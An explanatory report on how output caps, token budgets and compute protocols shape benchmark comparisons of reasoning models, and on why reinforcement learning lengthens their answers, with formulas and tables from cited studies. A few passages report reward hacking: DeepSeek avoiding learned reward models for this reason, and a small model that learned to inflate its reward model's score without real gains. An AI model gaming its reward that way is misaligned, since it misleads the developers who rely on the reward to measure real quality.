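# Controlling test-time compute and output length when comparing reasoning models on benchmarks

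## Why a benchmark score depends on how much a model may generate

Reasoning models are large language models that write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. On hard questions in mathematics, science and programming, they usually get more right when they are allowed to write more or try several times. A benchmark score therefore depends on both the model and the test conditions, and a gap between two published scores may come from either. To tell whether one model beats another, or whether a new training method worked, evaluators have to equalise the conditions or at least know what they were. They also have to define "budget", because the word is used for several different quantities.

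### Tokens, traces and checkable answers

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, small units that may be short words or pieces of longer ones. It generates its output one token at a time, and each token requires another round of computation. The number of tokens it generates is therefore a rough measure of test-time compute, also called inference compute, which is the computation a trained model uses to produce an answer.

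Much of that computation goes into the reasoning trace, the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. OpenAI does not show customers the raw trace but bills them for it as output.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a fixed way of grading them, and the usual score is the share that a model gets right. Graders of mathematics benchmarks mostly ignore the reasoning trace and check only the final answer. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) write a completed response as a pair (r, a), where r is the trace and a is the answer that a program extracts. If the program finds no answer, the response counts as invalid, however good the reasoning was.

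Answers that a program can check are also useful for training. In this kind of reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes responses to practice questions, a program grades them, and the training procedure makes the rewarded responses more likely. The reward can be as simple as 1 if the extracted answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise, as in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026). In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek added a second reward for putting the answer in the required format. The company avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task properly.

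A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one does not depend on length, so a correct answer after 20,000 tokens gets the same reward as one after 500.

### Serial and parallel compute

An evaluator with more compute can let the model write one longer trace (serial compute) or collect several responses to the same question (parallel compute), which is roughly like giving one student four hours or four students an hour each. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) defines serial (or "sequential") methods as those in which later computations build on earlier ones, and parallel methods as those in which the computations run independently.

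A single long trace and a set of independent responses fail in different ways. In a long trace, the model can build on intermediate results and correct its slips. But if it starts by misreading the question, it can recover only by revising its reasoning within that trace, as Hariri and colleagues point out. With independent responses, a misreading in one does not carry over to the others. However, they need a rule for choosing a final answer, such as taking the most common one or the one a scoring model rates highest, and the rule may select a wrong answer even when a correct one is among the candidates. Hybrid methods score several unfinished traces and extend only the promising ones.

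*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) draws on several earlier experiments and concludes that no way of using compute is consistently best. The kind of task seems to matter a good deal. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Parallel attempts helped most on two question-answering benchmarks, one in medicine and one in expert knowledge, and least on tasks where the model works step by step inside a computer environment that keeps its state. "10,000 tokens per question" is therefore an incomplete description of a test, because one trace of 10,000 tokens and ten traces of 1,000 take about the same compute to generate but can produce quite different scores.

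### Output cap, token budget and tokens used

The output cap is the most tokens a model may generate in one response. The token budget is the total allowed for one task, over all calls and attempts. The tokens used are those the model actually consumed.

Anthropic's developer interface has a setting for each of the two limits. The cap, max_tokens, is hard, so the response stops there even if it is incomplete. The task budget is advisory and covers everything the model does in answer to one user message, which may take many requests. The model receives a running countdown and paces itself, but it may overshoot a little. In an example from Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a user asks for a security audit of some code and sets a budget of 100,000 tokens. The model thinks, runs two commands, reads their results and writes a report. This takes three requests, which count for 5,000, 6,800 and 7,200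 tokens, or 19,000 in total. Describing this run as "100,000 tokens of compute" would overstate it by a factor of about five.

Gaps of that size also appear in published experiments. *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of prompting techniques on multiple-choice questions, found that models at a medium reasoning setting used an average of 590 to 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, or 7% to 20% of the number allowed. Doubling such a limit should change nothing, since the models never came near it.

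A low cap can cut a response off before it is finished (truncation), and most benchmark graders mark truncated responses wrong. OpenAI warns developers that a response can reach the limit during the reasoning, before any visible output, so the customer pays for the reasoning but receives no answer. It recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens when first trying its models.

Developers also offer effort settings, such as low, medium and high, which control how much a model reasons without fixing the number of tokens. OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones at the same setting. Two models that both run at "high" may therefore use very different numbers of tokens.

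A single experiment can involve several controls on generation. McFadyen and colleagues ran their main models at high effort settings, with 16,000 reasoning tokens per call and a total of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Terms also vary between papers. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) uses "token generation budget" for what this report calls an output cap. A reader who sees the word "budget" in a results table therefore has to check which quantity it refers to.

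### The score curve

Since the score changes with compute, the natural object to study is a function. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, writes it s(x): the score that a model reaches when it may spend x. The unit of x can be tokens, money or time. For a benchmark with right and wrong answers,

s(x) = E[ U(q, o) ],

where q is a question from the benchmark, o is the output that the model submits for q when it may spend x, and U is 1 if that output is correct and 0 if it is not. The average E runs over the questions and over the random choices that the model makes while sampling. Hariri and colleagues, who give a general version of this formula, note that nothing in it forces the curve to rise. More tokens usually help, but a model can also reason its way out of a correct answer.

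Suppose model A scores 40% and model B scores 20% when each may generate 1,000 tokens per question. At 16,000 tokens, A scores 50% and B scores 70%. If each model gains a constant number of points per doubling of tokens, A gains 2.5 points each time and B gains 12.5.

| Tokens per question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 42.5% | 32.5% |
| 4,000 | 45% | 45% |
| 8,000 | 47.5% | 57.5% |
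| 16,000 | 50% | 70% |

Model A is better below 4,000 tokens, model B is better above 4,000, and they tie at 4,000. Averaging the rows doesn't settle which is better overall, since both averages are 45%. Fixing a score and comparing the tokens needed to reach it doesn't settle it either, because A needs fewer tokens to reach 40% (1,000 versus about 3,000) but B needs fewer to reach 50% (about 5,300 versus 16,000). We can say which model is better only after choosing a token limit x or a target score, and the benchmark gives no reason to choose one value over another.

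*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six recent models on four mathematics benchmarks, first with 256,000 tokens available and then with limits from 32,000 down to 1,000. Accuracy fell as the limit tightened, but much faster for some models than for others, and models with more concise traces tended to lose less. Guedes de Souza and Panisson found that on all three benchmarks they used, the leading model changed with the token limit.

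An evaluator can measure s(x) by recording the score at successive points in one long run, or by starting separate runs, each with its own limit. METR observes that the two methods are comparable only if the model's behaviour at each moment depends on the past alone. A model that knows its limit may plan around it, just as a person who expects to have a week starts differently from a person with one day. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is in practice.

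### Reading a chart with a logarithmic compute axis

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024, made charts of this function familiar. One chart plotted o1's accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, against test-time compute. Accuracy rose steadily along a logarithmic compute axis, where each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor (1, 10, 100) rather than adding the same amount.

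The same announcement gave several scores for the same model on the 2024 contest. o1 averaged 74% with one response per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when it used a learned scoring function to re-rank 1,000 responses. Changing the protocol alone therefore raised o1's score by 19 points. The older model GPT-4o averaged 12%. The two models also differed in serial compute. ARC Prize, the organisation behind a set of visual puzzles, reported in *OpenAI o1 results* that 400 puzzles took o1 70 hours and GPT-4o 30 minutes.

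A straight line on such a chart has the equation

s(x) = a + b · log₁₀(x),

where a and b are constants. Multiplying x by ten adds b points, whatever x was to begin with. A gain of d points therefore always requires multiplying the compute by the same factor, 10^(d/b). Models A and B above would both appear as straight lines, with B's five times as steep.

OpenAI's o1 chart has no numbers on its compute axis, so the slope has to be estimated from other evidence. In *How well does RL scale*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that a climb from 20% to 80% for 100 times the inference compute is common on reasoning benchmarks, and is almost certainly what the o1 chart shows. If so, b is 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, and each ten-point gain requires about 2.15 times as much compute. A model that scores 20% at 1,000 tokens would then need about 1,150 more tokens to reach 30%, but about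 54,000 more to go from 70% to 80%.

Ord's earlier essay, *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), explains how to read these charts. He complains that a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis looks like healthy progress when returns are diminishing fast. The returns do diminish, but whether they are disappointing depends on what a token costs and what a correct answer is worth. His other observations are more useful for comparing models. A score cannot exceed 100%, so the line has to bend, and over a wide enough range of compute the curve looks like a stretched S. A straight middle section is also not evidence of clever reasoning, because repeated sampling, with a checker to pick out the correct answers, often produces one too.

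On such a chart, if one model's curve lies a fixed distance to the left of another's, the first model reaches every score with the same fraction of the second's compute. A steeper curve, or one that levels off higher, means that the model gains more from additional compute. These comparisons require the curves to cover overlapping ranges of compute. When OpenAI presented o3, the successor to o1, its scores on the ARC Prize puzzles were far higher than o1's. However, the low-compute version of o3 had used more than ten times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1, and the high-compute version more than a thousand times as much. Ord thought o3 was probably the better model for the compute it used, but the published results included no pair at equal compute to confirm this.

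### Ample compute or a given cost

People who ask which model is better usually want to know either what a model can do with ample compute or what it can do within a given budget. Guedes de Souza and Panisson distinguish the "ability to answer given enough tokens" from the "ability to answer within the budget", and they call both legitimate. To measure the first, an evaluator finds the score at which the model levels off as the budget grows. To measure the second, the evaluator fixes a budget and measures the score, or fixes a score and finds the smallest budget that reaches it.

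McFadyen and colleagues argue that both ends of the curve matter because results at high compute indicate what well-funded users could achieve, for good or ill, while results at low compute indicate what everyone else could achieve.

It is hard to know when a token budget is ample. If a model's score is still rising where the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* stresses. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found plateaus among the models of every release period it examined, but the largest useful number of tokens grew over time. A limit that was generous for one generation of models can thus hold back the next. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Noam Brown proposed evaluating models with curves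 of performance against compute instead of single numbers. A curve shows both how a model performs at each budget and whether its performance has levelled off, at least within the range the evaluator measured.

The choice of token limits can determine whether training appears to improve a model or make it worse. Suppose RL lengthens a model's typical response from 1,000 tokens to 16,000. Testing the model before and after RL, each time at its typical length, shows a gain of 30 points, from 40% to 70%. The gain is 20 points if both versions get 16,000 tokens, but if both get 1,000, the model scores 20 points lower after RL.

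## How reinforcement learning makes answers longer

In January 2025 DeepSeek described how it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that had only learned to continue text. The company skipped the usual intermediate stage, in which a model imitates worked solutions, and went straight to RL. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 with a single response per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses to the training questions grew steadily longer, until it was generating hundreds to thousands of tokens of reasoning per problem.

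The reward did not depend on length. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the growth to the model learning on its own to check its work and explore alternative approaches, which takes more tokens. The word "wait" suddenly became more frequent during training, and an intermediate version of the model interrupted one solution to write "That's an aha moment I can flag here". Many researchers accepted this explanation, and "aha moment" became shorthand for reasoning skill that emerges from RL.

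At step 8,200 of training, DeepSeek raised the model's output cap from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens per answer. Length and accuracy both jumped at that step, and DeepSeek attributes the jumps to the higher cap. Its description of the growth in length as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications" is therefore not quite right.

Other researchers soon questioned whether RL had created the new behaviour. In a February 2025 pilot study, *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues found aha moments in small-scale replications of R1-Zero before any RL had taken place. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), they then tested DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The base model already wrote phrases like "Aha" and "wait" in a fair number of its answers. R1-Zero did so more often, but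 its answers with such reflections were not necessarily more accurate. RL had apparently amplified an existing habit, but this does not explain why the answers got so much longer. Liu and colleagues looked for part of the reason in the formula that the training maximises.

### The GRPO objective

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question q, the model writes a group of G answers o₁, …, o_G, and a program gives each answer a reward Rᵢ. In the form that Liu and colleagues analyse, training then adjusts the model to increase

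J = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Aᵢ ) ] − β·KL,

where i runs over the answers in the group and t over the tokens in an answer.

- Aᵢ is the advantage, which compares an answer with the rest of its group: Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R). Every token in an answer gets the same advantage.
- ρᵢₜ is the probability that the updated model gives to token t, divided by the probability that the model gave it when it wrote the answer. Increasing J raises this ratio where the advantage is positive and lowers it where the advantage is negative.
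- The clip function limits ρᵢₜ to the range from 1−ε to 1+ε. Together with the minimum, it removes any benefit from moving a token's probability further than that in the desired direction.
- |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i. Dividing by it averages over the tokens of each answer before the formula averages over the group.
- KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, and β sets how heavily this counts. Liu and colleagues set β to zero.

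GRPO's main attraction is that it needs fewer computing resources than the older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO usually trains a second network to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

The model learns from a group of answers only if their rewards differ, because every advantage is zero when all the answers are right or all are wrong. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each problem in a popular training set of about 40,000 mathematics questions. Only 46.9% of the problems produced both right and wrong answers.

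Suppose the model writes four answers to a question, two right and two wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. GRPO then divides each advantage by the answer's length. The table gives the resulting weight on each token in thousandths, leaving out the factor 1/G that all four answers share. The last column shows the weights under Dr. GRPO, a modified version of GRPO.

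| Answer | Advantage | Length in tokens | Weight per token, GRPO | Weight per token, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | 1,500 | +0.67 | +0.125 |
| Right | +1 | 2,500 | +0.40 | +0.125 |
| Wrong | −1 | 1,000 | −1.00 | −0.125 |
| Wrong | −1 | 4,000 | −0.25 | −0.125 |

Under GRPO, each token of the 4,000-token wrong answer receives a quarter of the penalty that each token of the 1,000-token one receives. Liu and colleagues call this a length bias. Among right answers, GRPO reinforces each token of the short ones most strongly, but a model that still makes many mistakes can drift towards long wrong answers without reasoning any better.

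### Removing the length bias

Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") removes GRPO's divisions by the answer's length, |oᵢ|, and by the standard deviation of the rewards. In code, Liu and colleagues replace the length with a constant, such as the largest number of tokens the model may generate. With 4,000 as the constant, the advantages in the example become ±0.5 and every token gets a weight of ±0.125 thousandths.

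They justify this by deriving the direction in which the model's parameters should move to increase the expected reward. The result is a sum over tokens, where each token contributes its advantage (reward minus group average) times the gradient of its log-probability. Neither the length of the answer nor the standard deviation appears in this sum.

Dividing by the standard deviation has little direct effect on length, but it makes GRPO give extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. If four out of eight answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing by it doubles the advantages. If only one of eight is right, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and dividing by it triples them.

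To test the changes, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model from Alibaba, on MATH questions with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. At first, answers lengthened as rewards rose in both runs, as they had for R1-Zero. When rewards began to rise more slowly, the GRPO model's answers kept getting longer, but the Dr. GRPO model's answers did not grow as much. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model was about as accurate as the GRPO model, and its wrong answers were much shorter. Liu and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

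The experiment is good evidence that dividing by length causes some of the growth. The division is not the only cause, since answers also grew under Dr. GRPO.

It is less clear how far the finding applies to R1-Zero. The formula in DeepSeek's paper compares the probabilities of whole answers and does not divide by length, but the code may not match the formula. Liu and colleagues examined five public codebases for PPO, whose objective does not divide by length either, and found that all five divided by the length of the response. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every text segment has the same length. Replications that used PPO therefore had the bias too, even though PPO's objective seemed to rule it out.

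### Longer because longer answers are right

The simplest alternative explanation is that RL makes answers longer because longer answers to a question are more often right, and so are reinforced. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that GRPO lengthens answers under exactly this condition.

They look at the special token that ends an answer. An answer of |a| tokens contains |a| − 1 tokens that continue the text and one that stops it. Raising the probability of a continuing token makes stopping at that point less likely, and raising the probability of the end token makes it more likely. To find the net pressure towards length, Han and colleagues add up the advantages of all the continuing tokens in a group and subtract those of the end tokens. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the result simplifies to

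Φ = Σᵢ Aᵢ|aᵢ| = N·σ·(L_right − L_wrong),

where N is the number of answers, σ is the standard deviation of their rewards, and L_right and L_wrong are the average lengths of the right and wrong answers. If Φ is positive, training pushes towards longer answers. That happens only when the right answers are longer on average than the wrong ones. Han and colleagues conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever link between length and correctness the model's own answers already have, and that a model cannot earn more reward by padding.

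This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues because the two groups analyse different formulas. Han and colleagues use a variant from a method called DAPO, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead of by the length of each answer. Every token in a group then counts equally, so the proof is about a formula that lacks the bias Liu and colleagues describe.

In the table's four answers, the right ones average 2,000 tokens and the wrong ones 2,500, so Φ = 4 × 0.5 × (2,000 − 2,500) = −1,000, a push towards shorter answers. If we divide each advantage by the length of its answer and recalculate, the push almost vanishes, and the tiny remainder is towards longer answers. So when the wrong answers are the long ones, the length bias can lengthen answers just by cancelling the pressure that would otherwise shorten them.

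The count is a crude guide because it treats every token as an equally likely stopping place. The proof also assumes that every answer reaches its end token. An answer that hits the output cap has no end token and almost always earns a reward of zero, which discourages long answers.

Averages over whole benchmarks suggest that right answers are shorter than wrong ones. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) measured answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. On MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, its right answers averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519. On AIME 2024, the averages were 7,462 and 14,269. They also found that right answers were shorter on average in three other models, two of which were not reasoning models.

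These averages don't refute Han and colleagues' explanation, however. Hard problems draw longer answers and more mistakes, so wrong answers would be longer on average even if the longer attempts at each problem were more often right. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so a fair test of the explanation would have to do the same.

### Longer because most answers fail

Fatemi and colleagues propose a different explanation, that failure lengthens answers. They used PPO to train the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model on four olympiad problems, chosen because the model never solved them. Every answer received the same reward of −0.5, yet the answers grew longer, and the training loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) fell as they grew.

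They explain this with a theorem about PPO. Under the usual settings, the average loss for an answer of T tokens is roughly proportional to

−R / (T·(1 − λ)),

where R is the final reward minus what the model's value network had predicted, and λ is a setting just below 1 that makes the final reward count less for earlier tokens. When R is negative, the loss is positive and shrinks as T grows, so longer failures cost less. When R is positive, the loss is negative, and shorter successes lower it more. In their view, longer answers then sometimes happen to reach a correct solution, and RL reinforces those. Length would come first and accuracy second, which reverses DeepSeek's reading.

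This explanation is closer to that of Liu and colleagues than it looks. T is in the denominator because the code averages the loss over the tokens of each answer. If the code summed the loss instead, the main term would be −R/(1 − λ), whatever the length. The experiment with the four unsolvable problems therefore demonstrates the length bias in PPO, but it does not show that failure would lengthen answers without that bias.

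By contrast, when Fatemi and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on four unsolvable problems, its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. The rewards in each group were all equal, so the advantages were zero and only the KL term was left. Fatemi and colleagues point out that short answers probably incur a smaller KL penalty.

One theorem shows that, in groups with some correct answers, a negative advantage lowers the probability of the token that ended the answer, which makes the model more likely to continue. The theorem covers only that end token. Training also lowers the probability of the thousands of tokens that continued the wrong answer, which, by Han and colleagues' count, pushes the model towards stopping. A high failure rate doesn't make penalties dominate in GRPO either, because the advantages in each group sum to zero. If one answer in eight is right, it gets an advantage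 of about +2.65, and the seven wrong ones get about −0.38 each.

Fatemi and colleagues also object to the argument for Dr. GRPO. When an answer gets longer, they say, the sum over its tokens grows along with the denominator, so one cannot look at the denominator alone. Both wrong answers in the table do carry the same total weight under GRPO. Liu and colleagues object to this equal weighting. They argue that every token counts equally in the correct gradient, so the 4,000-token answer should weigh four times as much in total as the shorter one. Both groups still conclude that GRPO favours longer wrong answers and shorter right ones.

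Fatemi and colleagues' explanation predicts that answers should get shorter once a model can solve its training problems at least some of the time. They tested this on three sets of four AIME problems, which the model solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time at the start. In all three sets, and with both PPO and GRPO, accuracy rose while answers got shorter. They then used PPO on eight MATH problems to shorten the answers of existing reasoning models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers on MATH-500 fell from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, and its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. Their claim that accuracy held up or improved is true of the average over their four benchmarks. For both models they trained, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points on the three mathematics benchmarks, and a large gain on multiple-choice science questions offset those losses.

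Results from a larger training run fit the prediction less well. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO with checkable rewards to the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. On AIME 2024, the model's score rose from 52.4% to 57.1% and its answers shortened from 13,213 tokens to 11,079. On MATH-500, its score stayed at 92.1% and its answers lengthened from 3,994 tokens to 5,006. These are test problems, so they are weak evidence of what happened on the training problems, but they show that one training run can shorten answers on a hard benchmark and lengthen them on an easy one.

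To study the role of failure, Mu and colleagues trained two versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, one updated using only its right answers and the other using only its wrong ones. The two versions scored about the same on AIME 2024 (34.0% and 35.0%). With answers limited to 8,192 tokens, the version trained on wrong answers lost 5.3 points and the one trained on right answers lost 3.8.

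The length bias could have produced this difference, because it favours long answers when a model learns only from failures. Mu and colleagues repeated the training without it. The scores without the limit fell by less than two points, and the model trained on wrong answers still lost more under the limit (4.9 points against 3.7). They report scores for this check, not lengths, but the larger loss suggests that learning from failures leads to longer answers even without the division by length. This gives some independent support to the explanation of Fatemi and colleagues.

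In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trace the growth to another feature of GRPO. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to filler, so when an answer is right, RL reinforces the filler too. They argue that this even spread of credit, combined with the division by length, is the main reason answers grow.

Han and colleagues' method partly tests this, because it spreads credit less evenly. A second model finds the first mistake in each wrong answer, and the penalty largely excludes the tokens before it. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 65.7% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 61.7% under GRPO, and its answers were longer (1,506 tokens against 1,279). More precise credit doesn't necessarily shorten answers, and here it removed part of the penalty on long wrong ones.

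### When the bias shortens answers

The same division by length can also make answers shorter. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan compared GRPO with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), changing only the training formula. During training, the answers of a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

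GSPO replaces the separate probability ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. This makes training more stable for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. As a result of the single ratio, clipping removes whole answers from an update instead of single tokens. In practice, developers let probabilities rise further than they can fall before clipping applies, so clipping removes more wrong answers than right ones. The right answers then dominate the update, and among them the length bias favours the short ones.

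In GRPO, by contrast, right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update, and Liu, Yin and colleagues judge its bias "not very significant". The experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B suggests a stronger bias. Both groups may be right about their own setting, since the effect depends on how many long wrong answers a model writes.

LUSPO removes the length bias from GSPO by multiplying each answer's contribution by its length. Answers became about one and a half times as long. Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 3,940 tokens with LUSPO and 2,611 with GSPO, and it scored 14.7% instead of 11.8% on AIME 2024. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, the averages were 11,014 and 6,757 tokens, and the scores were 83.6% and 76.7%. Removing a length bias lengthened answers overall here, although it shortened wrong answers in another study. Because the higher scores came with longer answers, they may partly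 reflect extra test-time compute.

The training questions also affect answer length. With GSPO, the vision-language model's answers got shorter when it trained only on ViRL39K, a set of science questions with charts and diagrams, and longer when Liu, Yin and colleagues added competition mathematics problems. Both runs used the same formula, so the difference must come from the questions. The researchers attribute it to the more complex reasoning that the mathematics problems require. That explanation fits the view that RL lengthens answers where longer answers are more often right.

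### Longer because the judge prefers it

For many tasks, such as writing or giving advice, no program can check the answer, so developers usually train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers and use its scores as the reward. If the reward model scores longer answers higher, RL will lengthen answers even when the training formula is neutral about length and the task requires no reasoning.

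DeepSeek tried to prevent this when it trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero. It built the training data for its helpfulness reward model so that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. It also used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final RL stage, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

Li and colleagues measured how large the effect can be. They trained two chat models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, both with reasoning mode switched off, using GRPO and a publicly available reward model. They tested the models on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to open-ended requests. The table gives each score, with the average number of tokens in brackets. The last column shows results for GR³, their length-controlling version of GRPO.

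| Model and benchmark | Before RL | GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |

GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard and raised its score by 13.4 points. GR³ raised the score by 15.6 points and hardly changed the length, so the gain did not require longer answers. For Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval, GRPO nearly tripled the length and the score fell by 6 points. The model had learned to get higher scores from its reward model in a way that didn't carry over to another judge. The judges in such benchmarks may also score longer answers higher, which is why some evaluators adjust win rates for length.

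GR³ multiplies the reward of each answer by

1 / (1 + α·ℓ/ℓ̄),

where ℓ is the length of the answer, ℓ̄ is the average length in its group, and α is 0.33. An answer of average length keeps about 75% of its reward, and one of twice the average length keeps about 60%. Because the comparison is with other answers to the same question, a hard question can still get long answers.

A more common approach is to subtract a penalty for length from the reward. Li and colleagues found that at every penalty strength they tried, answers quickly became very short and their quality dropped. Subtraction can increase a bad answer's total reward simply because the answer is short, whereas with multiplication, shortening an answer whose reward is close to zero gains almost nothing. Under GR³, the chat models' answers first grew longer while quality was still improving, then shrank again.

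The method also worked with checkable rewards. It brought the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model to 94.0% on MATH-500 with an average of 1,764 tokens, compared with 92.1% and 5,006 tokens under ordinary GRPO.

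## Output caps and unfinished answers

Longer answers hit the output cap more often. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* gives an example in which Qwen3-8B had up to 8,192 tokens for an AIME 2025 problem about the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation. The model found the right approach within a few hundred tokens but used thousands more to recheck its work. It eventually calculated 51 + 67 − 1 = 117, which is correct, but the cap cut off its response at "answer is 11". The grading program could not extract an answer, so the response scored zero. A version of the model trained to write more concisely solved the problem in 1,897 tokens.

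If truncated responses always score zero, the score under a cap of c tokens is

s(c) = F(c) · a(c),

where F(c) is the share of responses that finish within the cap and a(c) is the share of finished responses that are right. Raising the cap can therefore raise a score even if the model reasons no better than before. A wordier model usually finishes fewer of its responses within a given cap, so the same cap costs it more.

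An output cap can reverse a comparison between a model and its own retrained version. Under a cap of 8,192 tokens, Qwen3-8B averaged 61.9% on four mathematics benchmarks, while one version retrained to answer concisely averaged 68.3%. Elsewhere in the same paper, the original model averages 72.5% on these benchmarks with answers averaging 9,244 tokens, so it must have had a higher cap there. The concise version's answers averaged only 2,313 tokens, so it had much less to gain from a higher cap.

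Unequal output limits are an even simpler way to get a misleading result. For the paper's main results, the researchers told Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro to think for at most 2,048 tokens, while their own models could generate 8,192. Their concise 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.7% and Gemini scored 54.4%, and the abstract claims that the method can beat Gemini at matched reasoning lengths. When the researchers gave Gemini about 8,000 tokens as well, it scored 88.0%, and its AIME score rose from 10% to 80%. They report this in an appendix, where they drop any claim to match such models on accuracy. Gemini's average response grew by only about 1,000 tokens, so the average doesn't show how much the lower limit had mattered on hard problems.

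Truncated responses can still be marked correct. When the researchers capped the smaller Qwen3-4B at 2,048 tokens, 93.3% of its responses hit the cap, yet its average score was 31.9%. The grading program must have found correct answers in many unfinished responses, presumably because the model had stated an answer and then kept checking it. How much a cap lowers scores therefore also depends on how the program extracts answers.

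Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, tested models on simple tasks such as adding or sorting a list of numbers. Under a cap of 1,024 tokens, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 53.5% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and from 69.5% to 44.3% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can't adapt their effort to the task. But Phi-4-reasoning's answers averaged 6,066 tokens without this cap, so the fall mostly measures truncation. The uncapped runs are better evidence, because the ordinary Phi-4 scored 78.9% with an average of 379 tokens, higher than both reasoning versions even when they could finish their much longer answers.

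### Four models at seven caps

Guedes de Souza and Panisson measured how the choice of cap affects rankings. They tested four open models, which were Meta's Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.3 70B, Alibaba's Qwen-3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B (8B means 8 billion parameters). The questions were 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, the 500 problems of MATH-500, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered each question under seven caps, which doubled from 64 to 4,096 tokens, giving 56,476 responses. They set the temperature to zero, so each model always picked the most probable token, and they counted truncated responses as wrong.

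The table shows part of the results for GSM8K.

| Model | Cap of 256 | Cap of 1,024 | Cap of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 62.4% | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 48.4% | 91.6% | 94.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 41.7% | 68.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 7.7% | 79.2% | 91.5% |

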